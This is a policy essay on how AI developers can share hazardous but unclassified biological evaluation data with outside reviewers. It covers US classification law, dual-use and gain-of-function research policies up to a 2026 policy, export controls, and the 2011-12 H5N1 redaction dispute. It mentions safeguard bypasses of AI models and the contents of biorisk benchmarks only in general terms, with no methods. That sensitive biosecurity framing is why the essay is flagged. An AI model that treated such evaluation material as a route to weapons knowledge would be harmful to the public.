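# Sharing hazardous biological evaluation data with reviewers when it is not classified

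## Why most dangerous biology is unclassified

Companies that build advanced AI models test whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. These tests produce hazardous records. A good set of questions about weapons-relevant laboratory work, with correct answers, would interest the people the developer is worried about. But outsiders need to see at least some of these records, because otherwise governments and the public have only the developer's word that a model is safe to release.

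Governments have long protected sensitive information by classifying it, which legally limits access to people with a security clearance. Classification covers little of the biological evidence about AI models, because private companies produce most of that evidence, the underlying science is largely published in open journals, and US officials have little power to make either one secret. Developers and reviewers rely instead on a mixture of research rules, redaction, restricted datasets, independent custodians and signed agreements, much of it voluntary.

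The basic vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. His typology, which the forum post *Types of information hazards* reproduces, includes the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea can raise the risk even when the idea is already known. In evaluations, a laboratory protocol is hazardous because of its details, but a company could also do harm without giving any details, by announcing which part of a weapons project its model helped with most.

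### What the records contain, and why a score is not enough

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), a guide to what developers might disclose and to whom. It lists information an evaluation may produce, including sample test tasks, participant profiles, threat models, methods, detailed analysis of results, private datasets and specific vulnerabilities of the model.

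A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators use to score a model. Its sensitive parts are the questions, the reference answers and the model's responses. A threat model describes who might attack, with what resources and by what route. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model, so its records can show where participants got stuck and what the model told them. Vulnerabilities include ways around a model's safeguards, which stay useful to an attacker until the developer fixes them.

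Reviewers receive this material as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. Such an argument might start with a test result, move to a claim about what novices can do in a laboratory, and end with a conclusion about release, but the published score supports only the first step.

Biological evaluation scores are hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It still finds substantial uncertainty about what such results mean for actual risk, because a weapon-maker also has to obtain materials and carry out difficult physical work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds the methods behind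 most biological evaluations so opaque that outsiders cannot know what they measure. It allows that developers might be withholding details to limit information hazards, but doubts that this is the whole explanation.

Uplift studies raise a similar difficulty. A realistic trial of weapons work could break national law or the treaties that ban such weapons, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Someone then has to judge whether the substitute is similar enough to the real work. Bengio and colleagues report that early studies found little or no effect from AI help, but that these studies had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and became outdated quickly as models improved. A later study, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that AI helped substantially on proxy tasks. Readers who know only the headline result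 of any of these studies cannot tell how far to rely on it.

There is also no agreed score at which a model becomes dangerous. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio expects risky biological capability to emerge along a spectrum of uplift, with no single clear line. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, for example, it had not established through testing that the model reached the relevant danger threshold, but it could not rule that out, so it applied stricter safeguards. A reviewer needs the evidence behind such a judgement to check it.

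### How American classification works

The rules for classifying information in the United States come mainly from *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. First, the official must have "original classification authority", a power held by the president, the vice president, designated agency heads and officials, and those they delegate it to. Second, the information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. Third, its subject must fall within a listed category. Fourth, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

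Information is classified as "Confidential" if its release is expected to cause damage, "Secret" if the damage would be serious and "Top Secret" if it would be exceptionally grave. To read it, a person needs both a clearance and a "need to know" that particular information.

Dangerous biology would often pass the subject test, because the listed categories include the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, but it fails the ownership test. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the policy's aim as preventing unauthorised access by people and foreign nations to information that the government holds. If a developer writes its own questions, runs them on its own model and pays for its own uplift study, the results are not produced by or for the government, and an official who finds them alarming has no power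 under the order to classify them.

The position changes when work is publicly funded or done for the government. If a contractor or grantee produces something that seems to need classification, the order requires that person to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the separate items do not. This provision would fit a benchmark assembled from open literature fairly well if the government owned it.

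Other provisions restrict classification. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, officials must leave it unclassified. They may not classify information to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment, and they may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

University science has a further protection, which dates from the Cold War. By the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting militarily useful work from open campuses. In 1982, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that for most university research the benefits of openness outweighed the military benefit to the Soviet Union. The committee, led by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, also identified a small "gray area"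 between open and classified work where some controls might make sense.

President Reagan set the federal policy in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, unlike proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded work, agencies are to use classification, and to decide whether it is needed before they award the grant. They may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it.

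This left federally funded science with two main options, open or classified. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the Reagan administration did not try to control the gray area between them, and later administrations reaffirmed the directive, including George W. Bush's after the September 2001 attacks. Stanford's university guidance, *Fundamental Research* (2021), still took its definition from NSDD-189 after an update in May 2025.

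The directive covers federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it does not apply to an AI company's privately funded testing. It does not require the company to publish its results, and it would not protect the company if a legislature imposed controls. The directive matters to AI evaluation mostly because it helped keep open the science that the tests and the models' knowledge depend on.

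### Nuclear secrets are different

Information about nuclear weapons design, by contrast, is "restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes it secret from the moment someone creates it, without any action by an official. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report, explains that this "born classified" rule can cover even privately sponsored research outside government laboratories. The only other exception to the ownership requirement concerns patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can impose secrecy on a patent application that a private inventor wholly owns, but this does not affect a company that never files for a patent on its test questions.

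The Fink committee, in its 2004 report, attributed biology's lack of a nuclear-style rule to a difference in materials. Knowing how a nuclear weapon works is easier than building one, which requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium and the industrial facilities to make them. Secrecy about design therefore adds to a physical barrier, and it hinders civilian science fairly little. In biology, the science that serves medicine is essentially the science that would serve an attacker, and many ordinary laboratories have the relevant capacity. The committee found no clear line between defensive and offensive knowledge.

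TheAI's volume of published biology research also mattered. The committee compared biology with cryptography, where the government tried in the late 1980s to require the National Security Agency to vet research papers. It dropped the attempt in exchange for an informal arrangement under which cryptographers often submitted papers to the agency voluntarily. But the leading cryptography journal then published only about 20 papers a year, and conferences added about 125. The American Society for Microbiology's 11 journals alone published 6,000. Screening that many papers looked daunting to the committee, and biologists, unlike cryptographers and nuclear physicists, had little history of working with security agencies.

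### The legal controls that remain

Export control is the closest thing to a general restriction on unclassified technical information. The State Department controls military items, and the Commerce Department controls goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, including dozens of microbes and certain related technology. These rules matter for review because giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, known as a "deemed export", and require a licence. A developer may therefore have to settle whether it needs a licence before showing its most technical results to a foreign specialist.

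Export controls leave wide gaps, however. Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, lawyers at Covington & Burling, told the National Academies in 2017 that the controls do not cover information released to Americans within the United States or material that enters the country. Nor does the sensitivity of information determine whether it is controlled. Under the Commerce rules, a researcher can remove otherwise unrestricted results from control by releasing them to the public, but may bring the work under control by agreeing to hold something back. This gives researchers an incentive to publish even when caution would favor withholding. Strosnider and Hindin also warned that extending the rules to privately generated research could provoke free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. The government had won such cases up to then, sometimes narrowly.

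The select agent rules are stricter, but they cover pathogens and toxins, not knowledge about them. Congress tightened them after the anthrax letters of 2001. Laboratories that hold a listed agent must register and report any theft, loss or release, and their researchers undergo background checks. These requirements can keep a dangerous sample from an unvetted person, but they do not cover publishing results or emailing someone a file of test questions about a listed virus.

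Contracts reach further into the private sector than either. A government funder can limit communication through the terms of a grant, and most grants for unclassified technical work require recipients who think their results warrant classification to withhold them and contact the agency. Funding terms also impose the federal policy on dual-use research of concern, which is life-science work that someone could misapply with little or no modification to cause serious harm. Private parties can agree to whatever secrecy they like, as companies that sponsor university research have done for decades. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so if a reviewer leaks a dataset, the developer may have a claim against the reviewer but none against strangers who download it.

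Developers that share evidence with a US federal agency risk its release under freedom-of-information law. Anyone may request the agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, even if somebody else owns the information. The exemption for national security secrets covers only information that officials have properly classified, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, so it does not protect ordinary evaluation data. The agency would have to find another ground for withholding the data, such as the protection of proprietary business information. Even then, an exemption only lets the agency refuse a request. It does not require the developer, or a private reviewer who holds the same file, to keep the data secret.

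Agencies have tried to restrict some unclassified information with labels such as "sensitive but unclassified." The Congressional Research Service's *“Sensitive But Unclassified” Information and Other Controls* describes how these labels and restrictive contract clauses spread after September 2001. The Fink committee objected that nobody could say what "sensitive" covered. It cited the Department of Energy, where Congress had introduced civil penalties for disclosing sensitive information. In January 2000 the department's general counsel concluded that it could not enforce the restrictions because neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the department's regulations defined the term.

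### What the government knows and cannot share

Some evidence about AI and biology is classified, but it tends to concern adversaries rather than the models that developers test. Bengio and colleagues write that relevant data "is also often classified", particularly data on how state actors use AI systems, and that the resulting gap adds to already substantial uncertainty about the size of the risk. They also found that evaluators report their own results in varying detail, or withhold them entirely because they are sensitive, so the public record is thin on both adversaries and models.

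Developers also lack information about threats. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that knowledge of how hostile actors pursue these capabilities will stay behind "highly classified walls", and that government and industry have no established channel for exchanging it in biology. Hersman cites a dispute over Anthropic's models as an example of the problems improvising can cause. In June 2026 the US government forced the company to take down two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of a safeguard bypass that Anthropic called narrow. Access returned on June 30 after the two sides reached an agreement. The dispute followed months of concern about cyberattacks, an area where information-sharing is better developed than in biology.

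Companies have been slow to publish what they observe about real users. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in September 2026 that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of its platform for developing biological weapons. A reviewer without a clearance may therefore understand a model's capabilities well but know relatively little about who would try to use them.

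### Should classification reach further?

One argument for extending classification to more biology is that it has trained officials, defined levels, clearances and sanctions, while a voluntary arrangement relies on goodwill and perhaps a contract. The Fink committee opposed new controls on biology, but it granted that arguments over classifying research take place within reasonably well-specified and understood rules, and it considered vague "sensitive" labels far more problematic. It also found broad agreement among scientists and the public that secrecy about nuclear weapons is justified. Someone who thinks an engineered pathogen could do comparable harm can fairly ask why the law should treat the two so differently. After 2001, some policymakers questioned whether the government should revisit its use of classification to control scientific results, according to the Congressional Research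 Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*.

Several people who want tighter control have asked for something milder than classification. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan and David Relman of Stanford argued to the National Academies that some life-science research belongs in the gray area that the Corson committee had identified, and may need restriction. Imperiale reasoned that the United States had a commanding technological lead when Reagan signed NSDD-189 and has since lost it, so even temporarily slowing access to dangerous information would have some value. Others at the same workshop drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if rivals have caught up, they too fund and publish work that someone could misuse, so withholding American work achieves less. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Jassi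 Pannu argued that because forecasts of AI capability have been poor, it is worth guarding against the worst case without knowing when it might arrive.

The Fink committee gave the fullest account of the drawbacks of secrecy. Major universities do not allow classified research on campus, so secrecy would cut biodefence off from the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who do much of the work. Errors would go uncorrected for longer, since fewer people could check results. Scientists might avoid studying infectious disease, or leave the country to study it. Secrecy would also make it harder to monitor compliance with the treaty against biological weapons. The committee concluded that mandatory information controls would be "difficult and expensive with little likely gain in genuine security".

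Ron Fouchier, who led a Dutch team in a 2011 dispute over publishing bird-flu research, estimated that as many as 100 organisations around the world needed his detailed data (The World, 2013). He thought information held by so many people would end up "on the street eventually".

The objections about volume and academic culture are weaker for AI evaluations. The committee was thinking of a whole science, with thousands of papers a year and a culture of publishing them. Evaluation data comes from far fewer places. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Much of the data was never going to appear in a journal, and any one dataset probably has far fewer legitimate readers than Fouchier's 100 organisations.

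A stronger objection is that classification would limit who can check the work. Developers share evaluation data so that outsiders can test their claims, and a clearance requirement would exclude many of those outsiders, including most foreign experts and any academic unwilling to accept the conditions. Those who remained could not explain publicly what had persuaded them. These limits may be justified for intelligence about a particular state's weapons programme, which the government can already classify. They seem too severe for a company's test questions and study records, at least while less drastic controls are available. Classifying that material would probably require an act of Congress anyway, as restricting nuclear designs and patents did.

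## Which dual-use research rules apply to evaluation data

Since 2012, the United States has had rules for unclassified biological research that could help someone do harm, and the latest replaced their predecessors in July 2026. These rules are tied to federal funding and to work with actual microbes and toxins, so they place almost no duties on an AI company that writes test questions at its own expense. They do bind the universities where many possible reviewers work. They also contain much of what the government has published about communicating dangerous but unclassified results, which developers can borrow from.

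### The Fink report and the definition of DURC

The Fink committee opposed secrecy for biology in 2004, but it wanted scientists to review some experiments before starting them. It named seven kinds: those that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective, confer resistance to useful drugs, make a microbe more virulent, make it spread more easily, change the hosts it infects, help it evade detection, or let someone turn it into a weapon. The biosafety committees that universities already ran for genetic engineering would review these "experiments of concern", and a national committee would take the difficult cases. The Fink committee left decisions about publication to scientists and journals.

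*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the later federal policies back to this report through the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government but cannot compel anyone. The board developed the label "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) and proposed a definition that the government adapted in 2012. DURC is life-science research that, on current understanding, experts can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose "a significant threat with broad potential consequences" to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

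The word "directly" is the main limit in this definition. It covers results that someone could misuse more or less as they stand, and leaves out the large amount of biology that might help an attacker only after years of further research. The definition also depends on what the results would let another person do, regardless of what happened in the laboratory. A file of expert questions and answers about weapons-relevant work could therefore arguably meet the definition, but the policies that used it added further conditions, which such a file fails.

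### The policies of 2012 and 2014

A dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu prompted the first policy, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), which applied to research that federal agencies conducted or funded. According to Hebbeler's slides for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, work needed extra oversight only if it met three conditions. It had to involve at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus. It had to aim to produce one of seven listed effects, which resembled the Fink committee's seven experiments. It also had to meet the definition of dual use research of concern (DURC).

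The funding agency carried out this review. It had to consider whether open access to the results would itself create risk, and then draw up a plan with the researchers to reduce that risk. The plan could specify what to communicate about the work, when, and possibly how widely. If such measures were not enough, the agency could request "voluntary redaction" of a paper (removing specific details before others see it), classify the research in line with NSDD-189, or withhold funding. An agency that could not change an existing grant had to ask the institution to cooperate, so its real power outside classification was over funding.

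*United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014) made universities and other institutions responsible for much of the reviewing when it took effect in September 2015. It used the same 15 agents and seven effects. Each institution needed a committee to assess the research and a contact person to deal with the funder, and it had to certify its compliance when it applied for money. An institution that broke the rules risked losing federal funding.

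The 2014 policy covered work with listed agents at American institutions that received federal life-science funds, even if the work itself was privately funded. Institutions without such funds were not covered, though the government "strongly encouraged" them to set up similar procedures. The policy's goal for publication remained free and open communication, and the DURC label did not generally mean that scientists should avoid conducting or communicating the research. NIH's companion guide, *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014), was meant to help institutions apply the policy.

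### Enhanced pathogens and the 2024 policy

Separate rules governed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. White House guidance in January 2017 led the Department of Health and Human Services to issue a framework that December. The framework covered research likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could spread widely and cause severe disease in people. A panel inside the department had to review each proposal for such research before the department funded it. One review criterion was that the researchers would communicate their results responsibly. The sanction, again, was refusal of funding. Klotz and Koblentz considered the principles reasonable but thought the department could strengthen the review process.

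By 2022, the NSABB was discussing a wider scope for reviews. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that the board wanted reviews to cover pathogens with low fatality rates, since the virus behind Covid-19 had a low rate and still caused a global disaster. The board also considered the risk from software, such as programs that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

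In May 2024, the White House merged the two sets of rules in the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*. One category covered dual use research of concern (DURC), and the other covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Institutions and funders shared the review of both, with closer federal scrutiny for the second. Researchers had to follow an approved plan for reducing risk, including the risk from communicating their results. The government enforced these requirements through the terms of federal funding. Oversight of work outside the two categories, including research done only on computers, was voluntary.

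According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter rules, gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky research it reviewed. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers who would have to apply the policy. The participants found the text long, repetitive and ambiguous, and one said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this".

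### Executive Order 14292

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace it within 120 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order also directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend such research in the United States at least until the new policy was ready. The order defined this research as work that enhances an agent's ability to cause disease or to spread, and added a list of outcomes similar to the earlier ones.

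The order created no new review board. NIH told its grant holders to check their own projects for work that might qualify and stopped accepting applications for such work. The order also set no new terms for publishing results, but it directed OSTP to develop a strategy for research that is not federally funded, which earlier policies had mostly not covered.

OSTP missed the 120-day deadline by more than ten months, and projects stayed frozen in the meantime. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of the controversy, reports 40 frozen projects, about half of them on tuberculosis.

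### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20 and released on July 28. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that involves a biological agent; seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes; and is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

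The seven outcomes closely follow the 2012 list. They are making an agent more harmful, undermining immunity or vaccines, helping the agent resist treatment or evade detection, increasing its stability or spread, changing the hosts or tissues it infects, making hosts more susceptible, and recreating an eradicated or extinct agent. The first includes creating mirror organisms, whose molecular building blocks are mirror images of those in natural life. But the policy drops the earlier list of 15 agents, so research on any microbe or toxin can now fall under the rules. The term DURC now appears only in the titles of the policies that this one replaces.

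A second prohibition covers research in a country of concern, or research abroad by an institution or individual of concern. The government is to maintain lists of all three. Agencies must assess the risk and the quality of local oversight before funding other foreign work that could pose a threat.

"Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research is a category between prohibited and ordinary research. It covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. An investigator who suspects that a proposal is in this category must analyse its risks and benefits with a committee at the institution. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, the investigator and committee must also write a plan to keep the work from becoming prohibited research. A new "independent third-party review body" then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides. Although the body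 is called independent, the federal agencies set it up, and its members are officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. It will publish an annual report that leaves out sensitive details.

The system still depends on investigators to recognise their own risky projects. They must declare in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy, and each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that say it does not. The penalties are heavier than before. After a violation, a researcher or institution can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Funding agreements must also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money through false statements.

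Much of this is not yet in effect. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. NIH has adopted the shorter deadline, which fell on November 17. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a compliance list with entries up to November 16, was still advising institutions to watch for that guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that suspended projects would stay suspended until the agency's own requirements were in place.

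### What it requires about information and publication

ASPR, the health department's office for emergency preparedness, published an official summary of the policy titled *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The summary lists "safeguarding knowledge related to high-risk experiments" among the policy's aims, but also says the government does not intend to impede researchers from publishing basic or applied work. The policy itself has no section on safeguarding knowledge, and the relevant provisions are scattered through it.

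The U.S. Government's definition of significant negative societal consequences covers substantially negative effects, "which could include an information hazard". Bostrom's term "information hazard" is therefore now part of the test for what the government will fund, at least on paper. Investigators must also consider "informational" risks when they assess a proposal. Their plans for reducing risk can include cybersecurity, limits on sharing information and advance notice to journal publishers.

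The policy's paragraph on publication is much less demanding. Authors must describe their precautions, any information controls that came with the funding, and the status of their institution's review if a journal wants covered research flagged in cover letters. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures and "could consider" examining such manuscripts more strictly. No official reads papers before publication. The policy also drops the 2012 provisions on requesting redaction and classifying results, although the government can still use its general power to classify federally funded work.

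The policy has one stricter sentence, under which research institutions "will avoid public release of information compromising national security", along with information that would compromise the security of research or reveal business secrets. The policy does not identify who decides what compromises national security or explain how this duty fits with NSDD-189's protection for unclassified fundamental research. The agencies' guidance may settle these questions, but until then a cautious university lawyer could read the sentence broadly.

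### AI and computer-only research

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, such as building models or using them to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. If a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that came out of such research, the usual tests apply. A federally funded researcher may therefore design an agent on a computer that they could not get federal money to make.

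The policy's only addition on AI is that OSTP will convene a group of agencies to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. It sets no deadline for the group, gives it no powers and requires no public report. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed an open letter a month earlier asking for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Such screening would also control a physical step and would not restrict information about biology.

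### How far the rules reach an AI company

Suppose an AI company hires virologists to write difficult laboratory questions with reference answers, tests its own system on them and pays for everything. It has no laboratory and no federal life-science funding.

The 2026 policy covers investigators and institutions that receive federal life-science funds, and the agencies that provide them, so it does not cover the company in this example. The policy counts corporations as research institutions and defines life-science research very broadly, to include bioinformatics and "all disciplines, methodologies, and applications of biology". But the government only "strongly encourages" unfunded institutions to adopt equivalent oversight, and only if they conduct the kinds of research that the policy describes. Ignoring that encouragement may affect an institution's later eligibility for federal funding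 and contracts, but the company is not doing that kind of research.

The larger obstacle to applying the policy is that no biological agent is involved. Writing a question about how a virus changed its host range does not alter any virus. The answer key may be an information hazard, but the policy counts information hazards only as a possible consequence of research with an agent. Running the questions on a model is also computational work, which the policy does not prohibit.

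The rules on publication do not apply either, because they concern investigators with covered projects and the journals they submit to. Federal dual-use policy, which is separate from export control, would therefore allow the company to post the entire question set online or refuse to show it to anyone. The earlier policies would have allowed the same, since they all depended on federal funding and work with pathogens or toxins.

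If the company accepted a federal life-science grant, it would have to check all its life-science research against the policy, including work it funded itself. It would also need a contact person, annual training and a review committee of at least five people with relevant expertise. The CITI Program, which trains research staff, points out that the policy contains two different descriptions of which institutions need such a committee. The duty to avoid releasing information that compromises national security would also apply to the company. The question set would still not be prohibited research, but publishing it carelessly could become a compliance problem.

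Laboratory studies are more likely to come under the rules. A company that wants to know whether its model helps novices with laboratory work may pay a university to run the trial. If the university receives federal life-science money, as most research universities do, it would have to screen the study even though the company was paying. A trial that used low-risk bacteria as a substitute would normally pass. If the work counted as potential gain-of-function research, the university would have to report it to its main federal funder every year, and the government would treat the report as proprietary business information where appropriate.

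The policy does not restrict a federally funded academic who only reads a developer's evidence, but it would apply if the academic proposed a follow-up experiment with a pathogen.

NIH (2026) proposed a broader biosafety policy in August, but it too would cover only supported institutions doing research with biohazards "in laboratory settings".

A developer can still adopt parts of these policies voluntarily. The 2012 policy separates content, timing and distribution, which is useful for test results because a developer might delay a detail instead of deleting it, or share it with only a few people. The 2026 policy requires that members of institutional committees have no conflict of interest with the research they review, and that institutions protect sensitive information with measures such as non-disclosure agreements. Both requirements would suit a panel examining a company's evidence.

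### The Canadian alternative

Unlike the American policies, Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009 also applies to privately funded research. It requires a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada for most work with human pathogens and toxins. Research applicants must explain how they will oversee the work, including its dual-use risks, and breaking the Act is an offence. But the Act, like the American policies, regulates pathogens and toxins, so a company that only writes evaluation questions would not need a licence. For the same reason, extending the American rules to private research would probably not cover most evaluation data.

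### Too weak or too broad

Critics who find the American rules too weak usually begin with their limited legal force. The Congressional Research Service notes that no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security carries enforceable penalties, and that policy generally does not cover private research beyond the select agent rules. The participants in the 2024 workshop worried that risky projects would move to less regulated places. In a footnote to the 2026 policy, the government replies that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation, and that a working group will explore options for privately funded work. The government is right about the law, but private research beyond the select agent rules remains generally uncovered. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would not change this, because its proposed board would review only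 proposals for federal funding.

The 2026 policy partly answers Lipsitch's earlier complaint about secrecy, because the new review body must publish an annual report. He remains unsure what the policy will mean in practice, and said that the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

Others argue that the policy goes too far. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon that she thought it was intended to chill all kinds of infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy's broad categories would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*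 that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. The frozen projects give these critics some support. According to 虎嗅网, the projects included studies of tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen.

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has defended the policy by arguing that some research is too risky to pursue and that everyone in biomedicine must help monitor risk. The policy allows the development of medical countermeasures, provides faster review in emergencies, and does not count an outcome as potential if experts consider it technically possible but highly unlikely. Because of these limits, the policy does not threaten all infectious disease research, contrary to the critics' charge, but whether the limits protect a particular tuberculosis project depends on guidance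 and reviewers that were not yet in place when the critics spoke.

Critics who call the rules too weak are right that they leave a gap for evaluation data, but the 2026 policy would fill it poorly. That policy regulates experiments that make an agent more dangerous, whereas test questions are dangerous because of what a reader can learn from them. The old definition of DURC fits better because it focuses on knowledge that someone could directly misapply. A binding rule based on that definition would need an act of Congress to reach private companies, and it would have to distinguish a hazardous answer key from a good virology textbook. If it carried the 2026 penalties, it could also reduce the supply of reviewers, since an academic who depends on federal grants might not risk losing them for five years to check a company's safety evidence.

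## What the H5N1 dispute of 2011–2012 showed about redaction

In December 2011, the NSABB advised two journals to publish papers on bird flu without the details that would let others repeat the work. The US government promised to find a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them. By the end of March 2012, the government still had no way to do this, and the NSABB had changed its advice. Both papers later appeared with their methods included. An AI developer faces a similar problem when it wants to publish its conclusions about a model but show the hazardous evidence only to reviewers.

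### The advice to redact

The papers, from teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, described bird flu that could spread between ferrets. The natural virus, H5N1, seldom passes from person to person, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. NIH had funded both teams but did not realise that the results could be misused until the researchers submitted them to journals. Fouchier sent his paper from the Netherlands to *Science* in the United States, and Kawaoka sent his from the United States to *Nature* in Britain. Because the manuscripts had to cross borders, export law later became part of the dispute.

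NIH referred the papers to the NSABB in October 2011. In 2005 the board had supported full publication of research on the 1918 pandemic virus. Its chair, Paul Keim, says in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that he wishes the members had spent more time on that decision. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously for redaction, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the first time it had advised withholding part of a paper. Its public statement, reported in the BBC's *Bird flu 'censorship' decision*, acknowledged that the research had clear benefits in alerting the world to a threat. The board reasoned that releasing the basic results without the methods would benefit society most at the least risk.

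The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees NIH, adopted this advice and sent it to the authors and editors. The department had no authority over either journal, and an earlier attempt to discourage a journal from publishing a paper had failed. In a statement reproduced in a National Academies timeline, the department called the recommendations non-binding and said the government was working on a way to give "those with a legitimate need" secure access to the details. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Keim made clear that the board had never meant to keep the details from such people.

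The editors treated this promise as a condition. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, quotes Bruce Alberts of *Science*, who said that many flu researchers had a bona fide need for the details to protect the public, and Philip Campbell of *Nature*, who said researchers' access to them was essential for public health. The NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records that both journals would consider leaving data out only if there were a way to share it with the relevant researchers and surveillance staff worldwide. Both research teams reluctantly agreed to the plan.

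Thirty-six leading flu researchers, including members of the two teams, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in research on how H5N1 spreads in January 2012. They extended it, and it lasted a year. The pause did not settle what to do about the two finished papers, which the journals were voluntarily holding back.

### The WHO meeting

The World Health Organization (WHO) gathered flu and public health specialists in Geneva that February to discuss the manuscripts. Fouchier's team needed a Dutch export licence even to show its work there. Henk Bleker, the junior minister responsible for such licences, described the conditions to parliament on March 8, in a debate transcribed in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2012). Only 19 people, identified by name and position, could receive the technical information. When the meeting ended, they had to return anything they had received,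 and a Dutch official supervised.

The meeting produced a letter calling for full publication, signed by 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. They did not want immediate publication. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) says the WHO wanted biosecurity and public communication dealt with first. The group had also considered redacting the papers and giving the withheld parts to selected recipients, but it found that international agreements and national laws would complicate this.

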